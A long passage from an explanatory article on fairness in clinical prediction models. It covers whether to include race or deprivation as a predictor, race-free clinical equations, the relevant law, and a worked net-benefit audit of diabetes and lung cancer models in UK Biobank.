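The 6.3-point gain in the last row is the largest, but it again comes from groups defined partly by the outcome, and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Generating images for everyone, without targeting the worst-off group, raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.1 points in that test. With groups defined by sex alone, both groups could gain, but the improvement was a quarter of a point. Blended photographs contain little information that wasn't in the originals, so these figures are a poor guide to the gains from adding real patients and could easily be too low.

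For real data, Zietlow and colleagues suggest testing the model on held-out people, collecting more data from the group with the highest error, retraining and repeating. Under certain conditions, this procedure is guaranteed to minimise the largest group error.

Training on more patients helps most when much of the error is variance, the part that comes from learning from a small sample. Reducing noise requires better predictors or more accurate measurements, not more patients. For example, if pulse oximeters misread oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, additional readings from the same devices will contain the same fault.

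Developers can get some idea of whether the worst-off group needs more patients or more informative predictors before paying for either. They can train the model with a quarter, half and then all of the group's training patients, and measure the group's sNB on held-out patients each time. If sNB is still rising when all the training patients are included, recruiting more will probably help. If it levelled off early, the money is better spent on new predictors or better measurements.

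## Deciding whether the model may use the protected attribute

The protected attribute is often an informative predictor that is already in the patient's record. If the groups differ in risk, a model that leaves out ethnicity, sex or deprivation underestimates risk in the higher-risk group, and some patients in that group miss treatment they need. Leaving the attribute out can still look fair because the model then applies the same formula to everybody.

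### What a model misses without ethnicity

Suppose a model predicts a disease from body weight alone, and people in a minority group have about three times the odds of the disease at any given weight.

| Weight | Group | People | True risk | Estimate without ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Majority | 6,000 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Lower | Minority | 600 | 12% | 4.7% |
| Higher | Majority | 3,000 | 9% | 10.8% |
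| Higher | Minority | 400 | 24% | 10.8% |

Without ethnicity, the best estimate for each weight category is the average over both groups. These estimates add up to 678 cases in the whole population, which matches the number of people who fall ill. In the minority group they add up to only 71 cases, but 168 people fall ill.

If the model omits ethnicity and the treatment threshold is 10%, doctors leave 600 people in the minority group untreated although their risk is 12%. They also treat 3,000 people in the majority group whose risk is 9%. If the model includes ethnicity, doctors get both decisions right. With a λ of 0.5, the minority group's sNB rises from 8,631 to 8,698 per 10,000 and the majority group's from 9,415 to 9,433. Both groups gain and the gap narrows by nearly 50, so including ethnicity is the better choice here whether the goal is maximin, the highest mean or the smallest gap.

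Including ethnicity in the model only works if the recorded difference in risk is real. Suppose both groups have a true risk of 12%, but doctors diagnose only half the cases in the minority group, which is a tenth of the population. A model that uses ethnicity estimates that group's risk at 6%, so its members go untreated, while a model without ethnicity estimates 11.4% for everyone, and everyone gets treatment. Comparing how well the two models fit can't reveal this bias in the labels, so developers have to find out why the recorded rates differ.

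### Omit it, include it or fit a model for each group

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared three options:

- Omit the attribute.
- Include it as a predictor in a single model. In a logistic regression, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of everyone in the group.
- Fit a separate model for each group, borrowing data from similar patients in other groups.

The third option tries to solve a problem of numbers. UK Biobank has 7,476 Black participants, of whom 320 developed diabetes within five years, which is not many for a model with dozens of candidate predictors. The method therefore adds everyone else's data, but gives more weight to people who resemble the target group:

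1. Fit a propensity model, which estimates the probability e that a person belongs to the target group, given their predictors.
2. Give each member of the target group a weight of 1.
3. Give everyone else a weight of [e/(1 − e)] × (share of people outside the group)/(share inside it), with a maximum of 1.
4. Fit the clinical model to everyone, multiplying each person's contribution to the log-loss by their weight.
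5. Repeat for every group, and use each group's model for its own members.

If the target group is a tenth of the population, the ratio of shares in step 3 is 9, and outsiders get these weights:

| Estimated chance of being in the group | Odds × 9 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 30% | 3.86 | 1 |

The middle column shows how common a person's combination of predictors is inside the group compared with outside it. A value of 0.47 means the combination is about half as common inside the group as outside it.

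Weighting is a compromise between fitting one unweighted model to everyone and using only the group's own data, and the weights trade bias against variance. The unweighted model keeps variance low, but no formula is exactly right, and the errors can bias predictions for a group. For example, if risk rises with age along a curve and the model assumes a straight line, the line fits best at the ages where most patients are. In UK Biobank, the median age was 58 for white participants and 50 for Black participants, so the line could fit Black participants worse. Using only the group's own data removes that bias but makes the estimates much noisier.

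Weighting does not help if people with the same predictors have different risks in different groups, and the derivation of the weights assumes that they don't. In the body-weight example, the minority group's own weighted model would still be badly wrong. The two groups have similar distributions of body weight, so people outside the minority group get weights of 0.9 and 1. The estimate for lighter people in the minority group therefore rises only from 4.7% to 4.8%, although their true risk is 12%.

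Developers can fix this by including ethnicity as a predictor in the weighted model, or by multiplying all the outsiders' weights by a "forgetting factor", as Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues did in a tree-based version of their models. A factor of 0.1 would raise the estimate in the example to 8.2%, and a factor of 0, which discards the outsiders, would raise it to 12%. Developers can choose the factor by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data.

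The weighted diabetes models did no better than a single model that included ethnicity. Omitting ethnicity reduced the benefit for Asian participants. For lung cancer, with deprivation as the attribute, all three options performed about equally well, perhaps because the models already included smoking.

### When a predictor means less in one group

Ethnicity can also be useful when another predictor is less reliable in one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied family history of colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using data from 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they developed the cancer slightly more often.

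A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but did not raise them among Black participants. This is probably because many Black participants with no recorded family history did have one, so the lack of a record was weaker evidence of low risk for them. A model that doesn't use race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. In this study, such a model underestimated risk in Black participants and overestimated it in white participants.

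Zink and colleagues then added race to the model and let the effect of family history differ by race. This improved calibration in both groups but barely changed the ranking of patients, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. It had a much larger effect on who would be screened, raising the share of Black participants among the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black participants had about 72% of the cancers.

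In the test data, that change moved about 1,600 of 19,500 places from white to Black participants. A large change in who gets care can therefore show up as only a tiny change in AUC. The result does not show how much anyone would benefit, because the study did not calculate net benefit and flagged a fixed share of people each time.

The result held when Zink and colleagues added education, income and health insurance to the models. They also tried other definitions of family history and of the cancer outcome. Still, they warn that race adjustment can fail if the model overfits or learns from a biased label.

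### Groups that lose when a model uses their attributes

Including an attribute can make a model worse for a particular group, even though it never makes the model fit its training data worse on average. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 101 people. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model without age or sex predicts that nobody has the disease and makes 50 errors.

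If the model now adds one amount to the score for being young and another for being female, it can't flag the young men and the older women without also flagging the young women, who get both amounts. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are among young women, for whom the simpler model made no errors. The remedy in this case is to give each combination of age and sex its own term.

Something similar happened in a real model for sleep apnoea. Adding age group and sex lowered its error rate in the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The rate fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

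Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a test for this, which they call fair use. Let R(g, m) be the error rate in group g under model m. The model passes if two conditions hold for every group:

- R(g, own version) ≤ R(g, model without the attributes)
- R(g, own version) ≤ R(g, version for any other group)

The first condition means that no group would do better if the model ignored the attributes. The second means that no group would do better by misreporting its membership. Checking both requires only one extra model, trained without the attributes.

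They applied the test to six clinical datasets. With the usual approach, a logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute, at least one group did significantly worse on error rate in four of the six. No method avoided harm in every dataset. Fitting a separate model for each group solved the problem in one heart dataset, but in an intensive care dataset it increased errors by 10% among HIV-positive patients over 30.

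In data on 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex to a model that predicted death lowered the error rate by 8.1 percentage points for white men, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men of other races. The error rate for men in the last group would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. These figures come from about 400 test patients split into six groups, so the effect sizes are very uncertain.

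With six groups, the test involves 36 comparisons, and some will look bad by chance unless the analyst corrects for multiple comparisons. When the goal is equity, developers should compare each group's standardized net benefit (sNB), rather than its error rate, with and without the attribute on held-out patients. If including the attribute lowers one group's sNB, developers can use the model without it for that group and the model with it for the others.

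### Equations that no longer use race

Medical societies have faced the same choice with equations that doctors use every day. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators have used race or ethnicity. By May 2026, societies had removed it from equations for kidney function, heart risk, lung function and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept it in equations for thoracic surgery and fracture risk because they judged that the accuracy lost by removing it would be unfair to underserved groups.

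The kidney equation shows why many doctors wanted race removed. It uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that the old version raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, based on a conjecture that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. This made their kidneys look healthier and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. If a clinic referred patients for a transplant when the result fell to 20, a Black patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would have scored about 20.9 and had to wait.

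In the diabetes and colorectal cancer models, by contrast, including ethnicity raised the estimated need of the higher-risk groups. So a general rule for or against using race would be a mistake. A hospital should first check which way the adjustment moves patients across the treatment threshold and whether the evidence supports it.

The American Heart Association replaced its older heart-risk equations with PREVENT, which does not use race. The ranking figures that Wang and colleagues calculated for PREVENT can't show whether leaving out race helped or harmed any group. Finding out would require comparing treatment decisions for the same patients with and without race in the model.

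The decision is harder for lung function, because the equations predict what is normal for a healthy person of a given age, sex and height. Doctors compare the patient's measurement with that prediction. The 2012 equations had separate predictions for four racial groups, and the 2022 version replaced them with a single prediction that gives all four groups equal weight.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that the new version still contains an assumption about race. Part of the average difference in lung function between Black and white people may come from pollution, hazardous work and other harmful exposures, which doctors should not treat as normal. They measured how far the new equation moves the prediction for Black adults towards the one for white adults:

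share = (new prediction − old Black prediction) / (old white prediction − old Black prediction)

In American survey data, the share was 62%, so using the new equation amounts to assuming that 62% of the difference came from harmful exposures. If the true share is lower, the equation will label too many healthy Black adults as impaired. If it is higher, the equation will still miss some Black adults who are ill.

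Suppose the old equation predicted that a Black man could breathe out 3.4 litres in one second, and a white man of the same age and height 3.9 litres. The new equation predicts about 3.7 litres for both. A Black man who breathes out 2.9 litres goes from 85% of the predicted value to 78%. If the cut-off is 80%, he may now get a diagnosis and treatment, but he may also fail a fitness test for firefighting or seem too frail for lung cancer surgery.

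American regulators had this second kind of effect in mind in 1978, when their cotton dust standard required a race adjustment so that employers would not turn away Black applicants. The same equation can therefore help a group in one decision and harm it in another, so the benefit has to be worked out for each decision. The societies do not seem to have framed the problem this way. Adibi and Sadatsafavi examined seven of the societies' policy documents and found that none used the terms of fairness research or cited its main results.

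### Is race too crude to be a predictor?

Race is at best a proxy for the causes of illness, and it can be a proxy for different causes in different places. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) compared lung volumes in UK Biobank and an American survey. After adjustment for age and sex, people recorded as "other or unknown" race had a shortfall of 445 millilitres in the British data and 695 in the American data, so a correction learned in one country could be quite inaccurate in the other.

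The study proposes replacing race with individual factors that explain the differences between groups. Researchers look for these factors, fit a model that includes them but not race, and compare it with the race-adjusted model in both the original data and new data. This is the best approach where it works, because it also distinguishes between people within a group. But it may not always work. In the colorectal cancer study, race still mattered after adjustment for income, education and insurance. Until researchers measure the missing factors, removing race makes the estimates too low for the higher-risk group.

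A second objection is that using race entrenches bias. Suriyakumar and colleagues worry that a race term can act as a "smoke screen", making health differences look like fixed facts about people and discouraging efforts to address their causes. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to how people interpret the model, and developers can partly address it by explaining what the term stands for. Suriyakumar and colleagues would still allow race in a model when there is evidence of a gain. They also want hospitals to keep recording race even if the model doesn't use it, because nobody can check performance by group without it.

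Leaving race out of a model doesn't remove bias. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of an algorithm that judged patients' need from their past health care and was biased even though it did not use race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that some image models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray in which doctors see no sign of it. Omitting race from the inputs of such a model may only make the influence of race harder to detect.

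The case for omitting the protected attribute is strongest when the label is biased and the recorded difference between groups comes from under-diagnosis. It is also strong when including the attribute brings no measurable gain, because patients then disclose sensitive information without benefiting from it.

### The legal position

American law does not ban race as a predictor in health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, but not tools for tasks such as scheduling and staffing.

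Under the rule (§ 92.210 in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations), hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex or another listed characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. A letter from the civil rights office of the health department, HHS, confirms that the rule does not prescribe particular steps.

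The duty to look for tools therefore depends on their inputs. It does not cover a model that omits ethnicity and underestimates a minority group's risk, like the one in the body-weight example, though the general ban on discrimination still applies. A hospital that wanted to protect patients would check models whether or not they use ethnicity.

In October 2025 a federal court narrowed the rule by striking down the parts that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. According to the Federal Register (2026) notice of that decision, the other provisions remain in force. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex.

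In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms a group without intent to discriminate, which is how most unfair prediction models do harm. The change took effect immediately, without public consultation, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a notice from LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers. Section 1557's rules require hospitals to follow the Title VI regulations, so the change probably makes it harder for the department to act against a model that unintentionally harms an ethnic group. Its effect on the separate duties in § 92.210 is less clear.

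In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids service providers, including hospitals, from treating people less favourably because of race, and allows no justification for doing so. It also forbids neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a disadvantage, unless they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A model that uses ethnicity could therefore be challenged as less favourable treatment, and one that ignores ethnicity could be challenged as a neutral rule that disadvantages a group. But the Act permits proportionate measures to meet a group's different needs, which may help a hospital defend a model that uses ethnicity to find more cases in a high-risk group.

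In the European Union, the Racial Equality Directive prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination in health care. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health to listed purposes, including providing care. National rules can be stricter, and developers in Denmark may have to leave ethnicity out of the model.

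## A worked audit of diabetes and lung cancer models

Even where the law lets a model use ethnicity or deprivation, a health service still has to find out whether patients benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues checked this in UK Biobank for a diabetes model and a lung cancer model. Another team could repeat the audit on its own records:

1. Name the decision and the outcome that would justify it. For a lifestyle programme, the outcome was type 2 diabetes within five years. For a CT scan, it was lung cancer within six years.
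2. Choose groups with a known inequality. Type 2 diabetes is three to five times as common in Britain's minority ethnic communities, so the diabetes audit compared ethnic groups. British lung screening has made deprived areas a priority, so the cancer audit compared fifths of the cohort by Townsend score, a measure of deprivation.
3. Set t* and λ. The study used 15% and 0.58 for diabetes, and 1.5% and 0.20 for lung cancer.
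4. Fit the candidate models: one without the protected attribute, one with it, and a set of weighted models, one for each group.
5. Correct for optimism, because a model does better on the patients it learned from than on new ones. The researchers refitted each model on 500 resampled versions of the data, measured how much worse it did on the original data than on the resample, and subtracted the average difference.
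6. Calculate each group's sNB under each model and under a policy of treating no one.
7. If places are limited, look for the group cut-offs that make the best use of them.

### Diabetes

These results are for the single model that includes ethnicity. All sNBs, gains and gaps in this section are per 10,000 people. The last column is the gain divided by λπ, the most any model could add.

| Group | People | Cases in five years | sNB if nobody is treated | sNB with the model | Gain | Share of attainable gain |
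|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10,303 | 640 | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 | 15% |
| Black | 7,476 | 320 | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 | 10% |
| Other | 8,363 | 270 | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 | 6% |
| White | 450,214 | 8,933 | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 | 6% |

Every group gained, and the worst-off group gained most. The gap between white and Asian participants fell by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373. The average gap between the white group and the other three groups fell by 24 (13 to 33).

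For the Asian participants, the gain is equivalent to preventing 57 of their 640 cases with no needless referrals. White participants gained very little each, but received about four fifths of the total benefit because there are so many of them.

Most of the inequality remains. Even a perfect model would raise the Asian group only to about 9,740, because the programme prevents 58% of cases. That is still below the 9,801 for white participants with nobody treated. The model is also far from perfect, and developers could probably improve it, because its candidate predictors included waist size, blood pressure and family history but no measurement of blood sugar.

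Leaving out ethnicity reduced the Asian group's gain by 32 units (16 to 49), more than half of the total. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and other minority participants. Including it corrected the average estimate, but in these three groups all the models still gave estimates that were too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

The researchers also tried XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. It performed about as well as logistic regression and also did better with ethnicity as a predictor. They tested it on a random 15% of the cohort, which would contain only about 96 of the Asian group's cases, too few for this comparison to detect small differences.

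### What each goal chooses for diabetes

Maximin picks the model with ethnicity because the Asian group is the worst off under every option and does best under this one. This model also has the smallest gap of the policies compared. It very likely has the highest mean benefit too, but a small loss in the white group would reverse that. The Asian group's gain of 32 units per 10,000 amounts to 33 cases' worth of benefit among 10,303 participants, while a loss of one unit per 10,000 in the white group would amount to 45.

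The random 5% policy described earlier also narrows the white–Asian gap, by harming both groups. The preprint of the study reports that the gap narrows by 25, but the sNB formula gives a loss of 30 for the Asian group and 44 for the white group, which narrows it by only 14. The formula gives 25 if λ is 1 instead of 0.58, so the simulation probably left out the treatment weight. Chance variation in a single random draw is unlikely to explain the difference.

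If the model's gains also leave out the weight, they are all about 1.7 times as large as they should be. With the gains corrected, every group would still gain, and the gap would narrow by 28 instead of 48. The researchers have published their code, so anyone reusing the figures can recalculate them.

A rule that minimized the gap across all possible policies would do far more damage than the random 5%. The Asian group is at 9,435, and the rule could bring the white group down to that level by dropping the model for white participants and referring a random 41% of them, about 186,000 people.

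### Lung cancer screening without a limit

The lung cancer audit covered 480,488 people. A threshold of 1.5% means accepting up to 66 scans of people who will not develop lung cancer for each scan of someone who will. In the table, the values for screening nobody come from the number of cases in each fifth.

| Fifth by deprivation | Current smokers | Lung cancers in six years | sNB if nobody is screened | sNB with the model |
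|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least deprived | 6% | 236 | 9,975 | 9,976 |
| Second | 7% | 289 | 9,970 | 9,971 |
| Third | 9% | 299 | 9,969 | 9,970 |
| Fourth | 12% | 393 | 9,959 | 9,961 |
| Most deprived | 19% | 644 | 9,933 | 9,938 |

The most deprived fifth gained 5.0 units (4.2 to 5.8) and the fourth gained 2.1 (1.6 to 2.6). The gap between the top and bottom fifths fell from 42 to 38. As with diabetes, using a model is better than screening no one by maximin, by mean benefit and by the size of the gap.

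The amounts are small because lung cancer is rare and screening prevents only a fifth of deaths from it. For the 95,998 people in the most deprived fifth, the gain is equivalent to 48 of the 644 people with cancer avoiding all its consequences.

### Why a cap on scans creates a conflict

At the 1.5% threshold, the models flagged 4.8% to 4.9% of the cohort, or about 23,000 people. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then asked what would happen if a health service could scan only 3% (about 14,400 people) or 1% (about 4,800).

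Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish polar from non-polar decisions. A decision is polar if one result of the prediction leads to something patients generally prefer, as when a model is used to ration scarce care among patients who could all benefit. It is non-polar if the model is used only to weigh benefit against harm for each person. Without a cap, lung screening is non-polar, because someone with a 1% risk is better off without a scan and so is not wronged by not being flagged. Under a 3% cap, however, someone with a 2% risk would benefit from a scan and may not get one. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness concerns apply specifically to polar decisions.

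A simple way to handle a cap is to let capacity set the cut-off. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* does this for palliative care by choosing the share of patients for whom the model should raise an alert. A lung screening service would rank everybody by risk and scan the top 3%. As with the 800 treatment places, this gives the highest mean if the risks are well calibrated, but other allocations may be better for the most deprived fifth.

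### Building the Pareto front

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues looked for those allocations by giving the most deprived fifth one cut-off and everyone else another:

1. List the possible cut-offs for each of the two groups, from 1.5% to 10%.
2. For each pair of cut-offs, count the people flagged, and discard the pair if there are more of them than scans.
3. Calculate the sNB of the most deprived fifth and of the whole population for every pair that is left.
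4. Discard a pair if another does at least as well on both figures and better on one. The pairs that survive form the Pareto front.

When scanners are scarce, the cut-off for a scan can rise well above 1.5%, but t* in the sNB formula stays at 1.5% because the shortage doesn't change how much harm a needless scan does.

Take an invented population of 10,000, with 2,000 people in the most deprived fifth, and a clinic with 240 scans:

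| Cut-off | Flagged in the most deprived fifth | Of whom will have cancer | Flagged elsewhere | Of whom will have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 200 | 8 | 300 | 10 |
| 3% | 100 | 6 | 130 | 6 |
| 6% | 40 | 4 | 30 | 2 |

Three cut-offs in each group make nine pairs, and five of them fit within 240 scans. The gains below are relative to screening no one:

| Cut-off in the most deprived fifth | Cut-off elsewhere | Scans | Gain in the most deprived fifth | Gain in the whole population | On the front? |
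|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 230 | 4.6 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 1.5% | 6% | 230 | 5.1 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 3% | 6% | 130 | 4.6 | 1.2 | No |
| 6% | 3% | 170 | 3.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 6% | 6% | 70 | 3.5 | 1.0 | No |

The last three pairs are wasteful because a cut-off of 3% in both groups is at least as good for the most deprived fifth as any of them, and better for the population. Of the first two pairs, the first is best if the goal is the highest mean, and the second is best if the goal is maximin.

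### Reading the front in UK Biobank

In the real data, the most deprived fifth stays the worst off whatever cut-offs are used, because screening adds only a few units and the next fifth is more than 20 units ahead. Maximin therefore means maximising that group's sNB.

For the model that included deprivation, the study reports how much each figure varied along the front:

| Cap on scans | Range of overall sNB | Range of sNB in the most deprived fifth |
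|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the differences in overall benefit very small and those in the most deprived fifth relatively large. Comparing the two directly understates what other people lose when scans move to the most deprived, because the two columns average over different numbers of people. A rise of 4.2 in one fifth of the population adds only 0.84 to the overall figure. If the overall figure still falls by 0.8, the other four fifths must together have lost about twice as much as the most deprived fifth gained. Under the 1% cap, they lose about 2.3 units for each unit the most deprived fifth gains.

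The ranges look too large. Under the 3% cap, the other four fifths would have to lose about 2 units per 10,000 of their own members, but screening adds only about 1.3 for them even with unlimited scans. Leaving out λ would explain this too. Multiplying by 0.20 turns the 3% ranges into 0.16 overall and 0.84 for the most deprived fifth, which are possible. The correction doesn't change the exchange rate of about two to one, because that rate doesn't depend on λ.

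With either cap, the goals now disagree:

- The highest mean chooses the end of the front with the best overall sNB.
- Maximin chooses the other end, at a cost of about two units elsewhere for each unit gained.
- The smallest gap calls for scanning everyone above 1.5% in the most deprived fifth, as far as the cap allows, and as few people as possible elsewhere, even if scans are left over.

The English survey weight from the earlier example, about 3.5 on the poorest fifth, favours the maximin end. The Dutch survey estimate, about 1.8 by the same method, slightly favours the highest mean. The two-to-one trade-off is an average over the whole front. Moving the first scans sacrifices less than that and moving the last sacrifices more, so many people would probably choose a point between the two ends.

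### Adding capacity instead

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note that a service could find more resources instead of choosing a point on the front. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) shows how to estimate the value of those extra resources in advance. It defines a model's realized net benefit as the net benefit it can achieve with limited resources. If a model flags eight patients for intensive care and only three beds are free, five of them get no benefit from the flag.

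The case studies use a hypothetical admission model. An absolute limit, such as three beds, reduces the realized net benefit. A relative limit allows extra places, for instance by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the loss, but a false positive does more harm in a converted bed, so only a higher risk justifies using one.

A lung screening service could treat evening sessions or a hired mobile scanner in the same way. It should calculate the realized figure for each group as well as overall. If the service raises a single cut-off, people just above the old one lose their scans, so a group with many of its members there loses most.

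### How far to trust the results

The finding that ethnicity helps in the diabetes model is fairly secure. Wang and colleagues report that some decision-curve researchers want compelling evidence before drawing different conclusions for different subgroups, because subgroup data are often sparse. The result for Asian participants probably meets that standard, since its confidence interval is well away from zero and the underestimated risks explain the loss. The sizes of the gains for Black and other minority participants are less certain because they are based on 320 and 270 cases, respectively.

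The direction of the result does not depend heavily on the assumed treatment effect. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used the same λ for every ethnic group, but with the threshold unchanged, the lifestyle programme would have to be about eight times as effective in white participants as in Asian participants before the model stopped narrowing the gap between them.

The 15% threshold is harder to defend. It comes from how doctors use the Leicester risk score, which is designed to detect undiagnosed diabetes and impaired glucose regulation. A cut-off for finding people who already have these conditions may not suit a forecast of who will develop diabetes in the next five years.

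UK Biobank also consists of volunteers aged 40 to 70 when they joined, and volunteers tend to be healthier than people who decline to take part. The true levels of sNB are therefore probably lower than in the study. The gaps could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the healthier members of each group were equally likely to volunteer.

Nobody has used these models to treat patients, so the gains are calculations. They are also larger than a hospital should expect, because they are measured against treating no one, while family doctors already refer some patients to lifestyle programmes without a model. The palliative care study assumes that clinicians sometimes act without an alert, and so counts only the benefit that a model adds to usual care. A diabetes audit could do the same by using each group's current referral rate as the baseline. This could change the equity result, since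 a model adds most for a group that doctors currently overlook.

### Later work on the measure

The journal *Epidemiology* published the study online in December 2025. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend that developers report sNB routinely, but so far other researchers seem to have discussed the measure more than they have used it.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) build on net benefit but object that it combines true and false positives linearly, so it can't represent a patient who is averse to risk. They also object that it reduces care to one decision, whereas their example involves two. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two years old. If the risk reaches 2%, doctors take a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable, and the result helps them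 decide whether to give antibiotics.

The first version of UTICalc used race. The third dropped it and added the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. This cut the difference in recall between Black children and others from 44 to 14 percentage points. It also changed many decisions:

| | Children tested | Newly recommended a catheter | No longer recommended one |
|---|---|---|---|
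| Black children | 112 | 27 | 7 |
| Other children | 180 | 8 | 35 |

Yet average expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.95. The difference between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, and Black children were slightly better off under both versions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a large improvement in equal opportunity did not improve fairness in outcomes.

That conclusion is plausible, since equal recall doesn't reliably indicate equal benefit, but the evidence for it is weak. They report that the change in the utility difference is not significant, with a p-value of 0.44, but they also give the change as 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally count as strong evidence of a change. The utilities are also a poor measure of how well the children fared, because they come from hospital prices, such as $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit and about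 $24 for inserting a catheter. They leave out a child's pain and any lasting damage from an infection that doctors missed.

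## Checking that the right group has been identified

Maximin directs help to the group that analysts identify as worst off. If they identify the wrong group, a hospital can follow the rule correctly and still take treatment places from the people who need them most. Many of the errors that lead to a wrong choice bias a group's figures in a predictable direction, so analysts can often tell which groups are probably doing worse than they appear.

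### A label that measures something else

The American algorithm mentioned earlier, which used costs to measure need, is the best-documented case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to its scores, inputs and outcomes for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. It automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

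The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Checking calibration against cost would have revealed almost nothing wrong. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. For the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, perhaps because they had poorer access to care or less trust in doctors. A score that predicts cost accurately therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

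A cost label also shrinks the difference between the groups. On average, Black patients cost 12% more than white patients but had 58% more active conditions, so they were worse off by both measures. If they had only 30% more conditions, and each group's cost per condition were unchanged, they would have cost about 8% less than white patients, and white patients would have been the worse-off group according to the cost label.

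Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores under each model:

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

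The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any special fairness method.

The study also reports that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is less useful as a forecast because it comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black patients based on their actual illnesses, which are not known in advance.

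A count of chronic conditions leaves out any that a doctor has not diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this with blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

### Disease that doctors miss

Subgroup net benefit starts from 1 − π, the share of a group without the outcome, so every missed diagnosis makes the group look healthier. Suppose two groups have 10,000 people each, and a diabetes model has t* = 15% and λ = 0.58. In the first group, 800 people will develop diabetes but doctors diagnose only half of them. In the second, 500 will, and doctors diagnose them all. Gains and sNBs are per 10,000:

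| | First group, from the records | First group, in reality | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 400 | 800 | 500 |
| sNB if nobody is treated | 9,600 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| People flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| True positives | 150 | 300 | 250 |
| Gain from the model | 0 | 102 | 78 |
| sNB with the model | 9,600 | 9,302 | 9,578 |

The records put the second group last, although the first is really worse off by 276 units.

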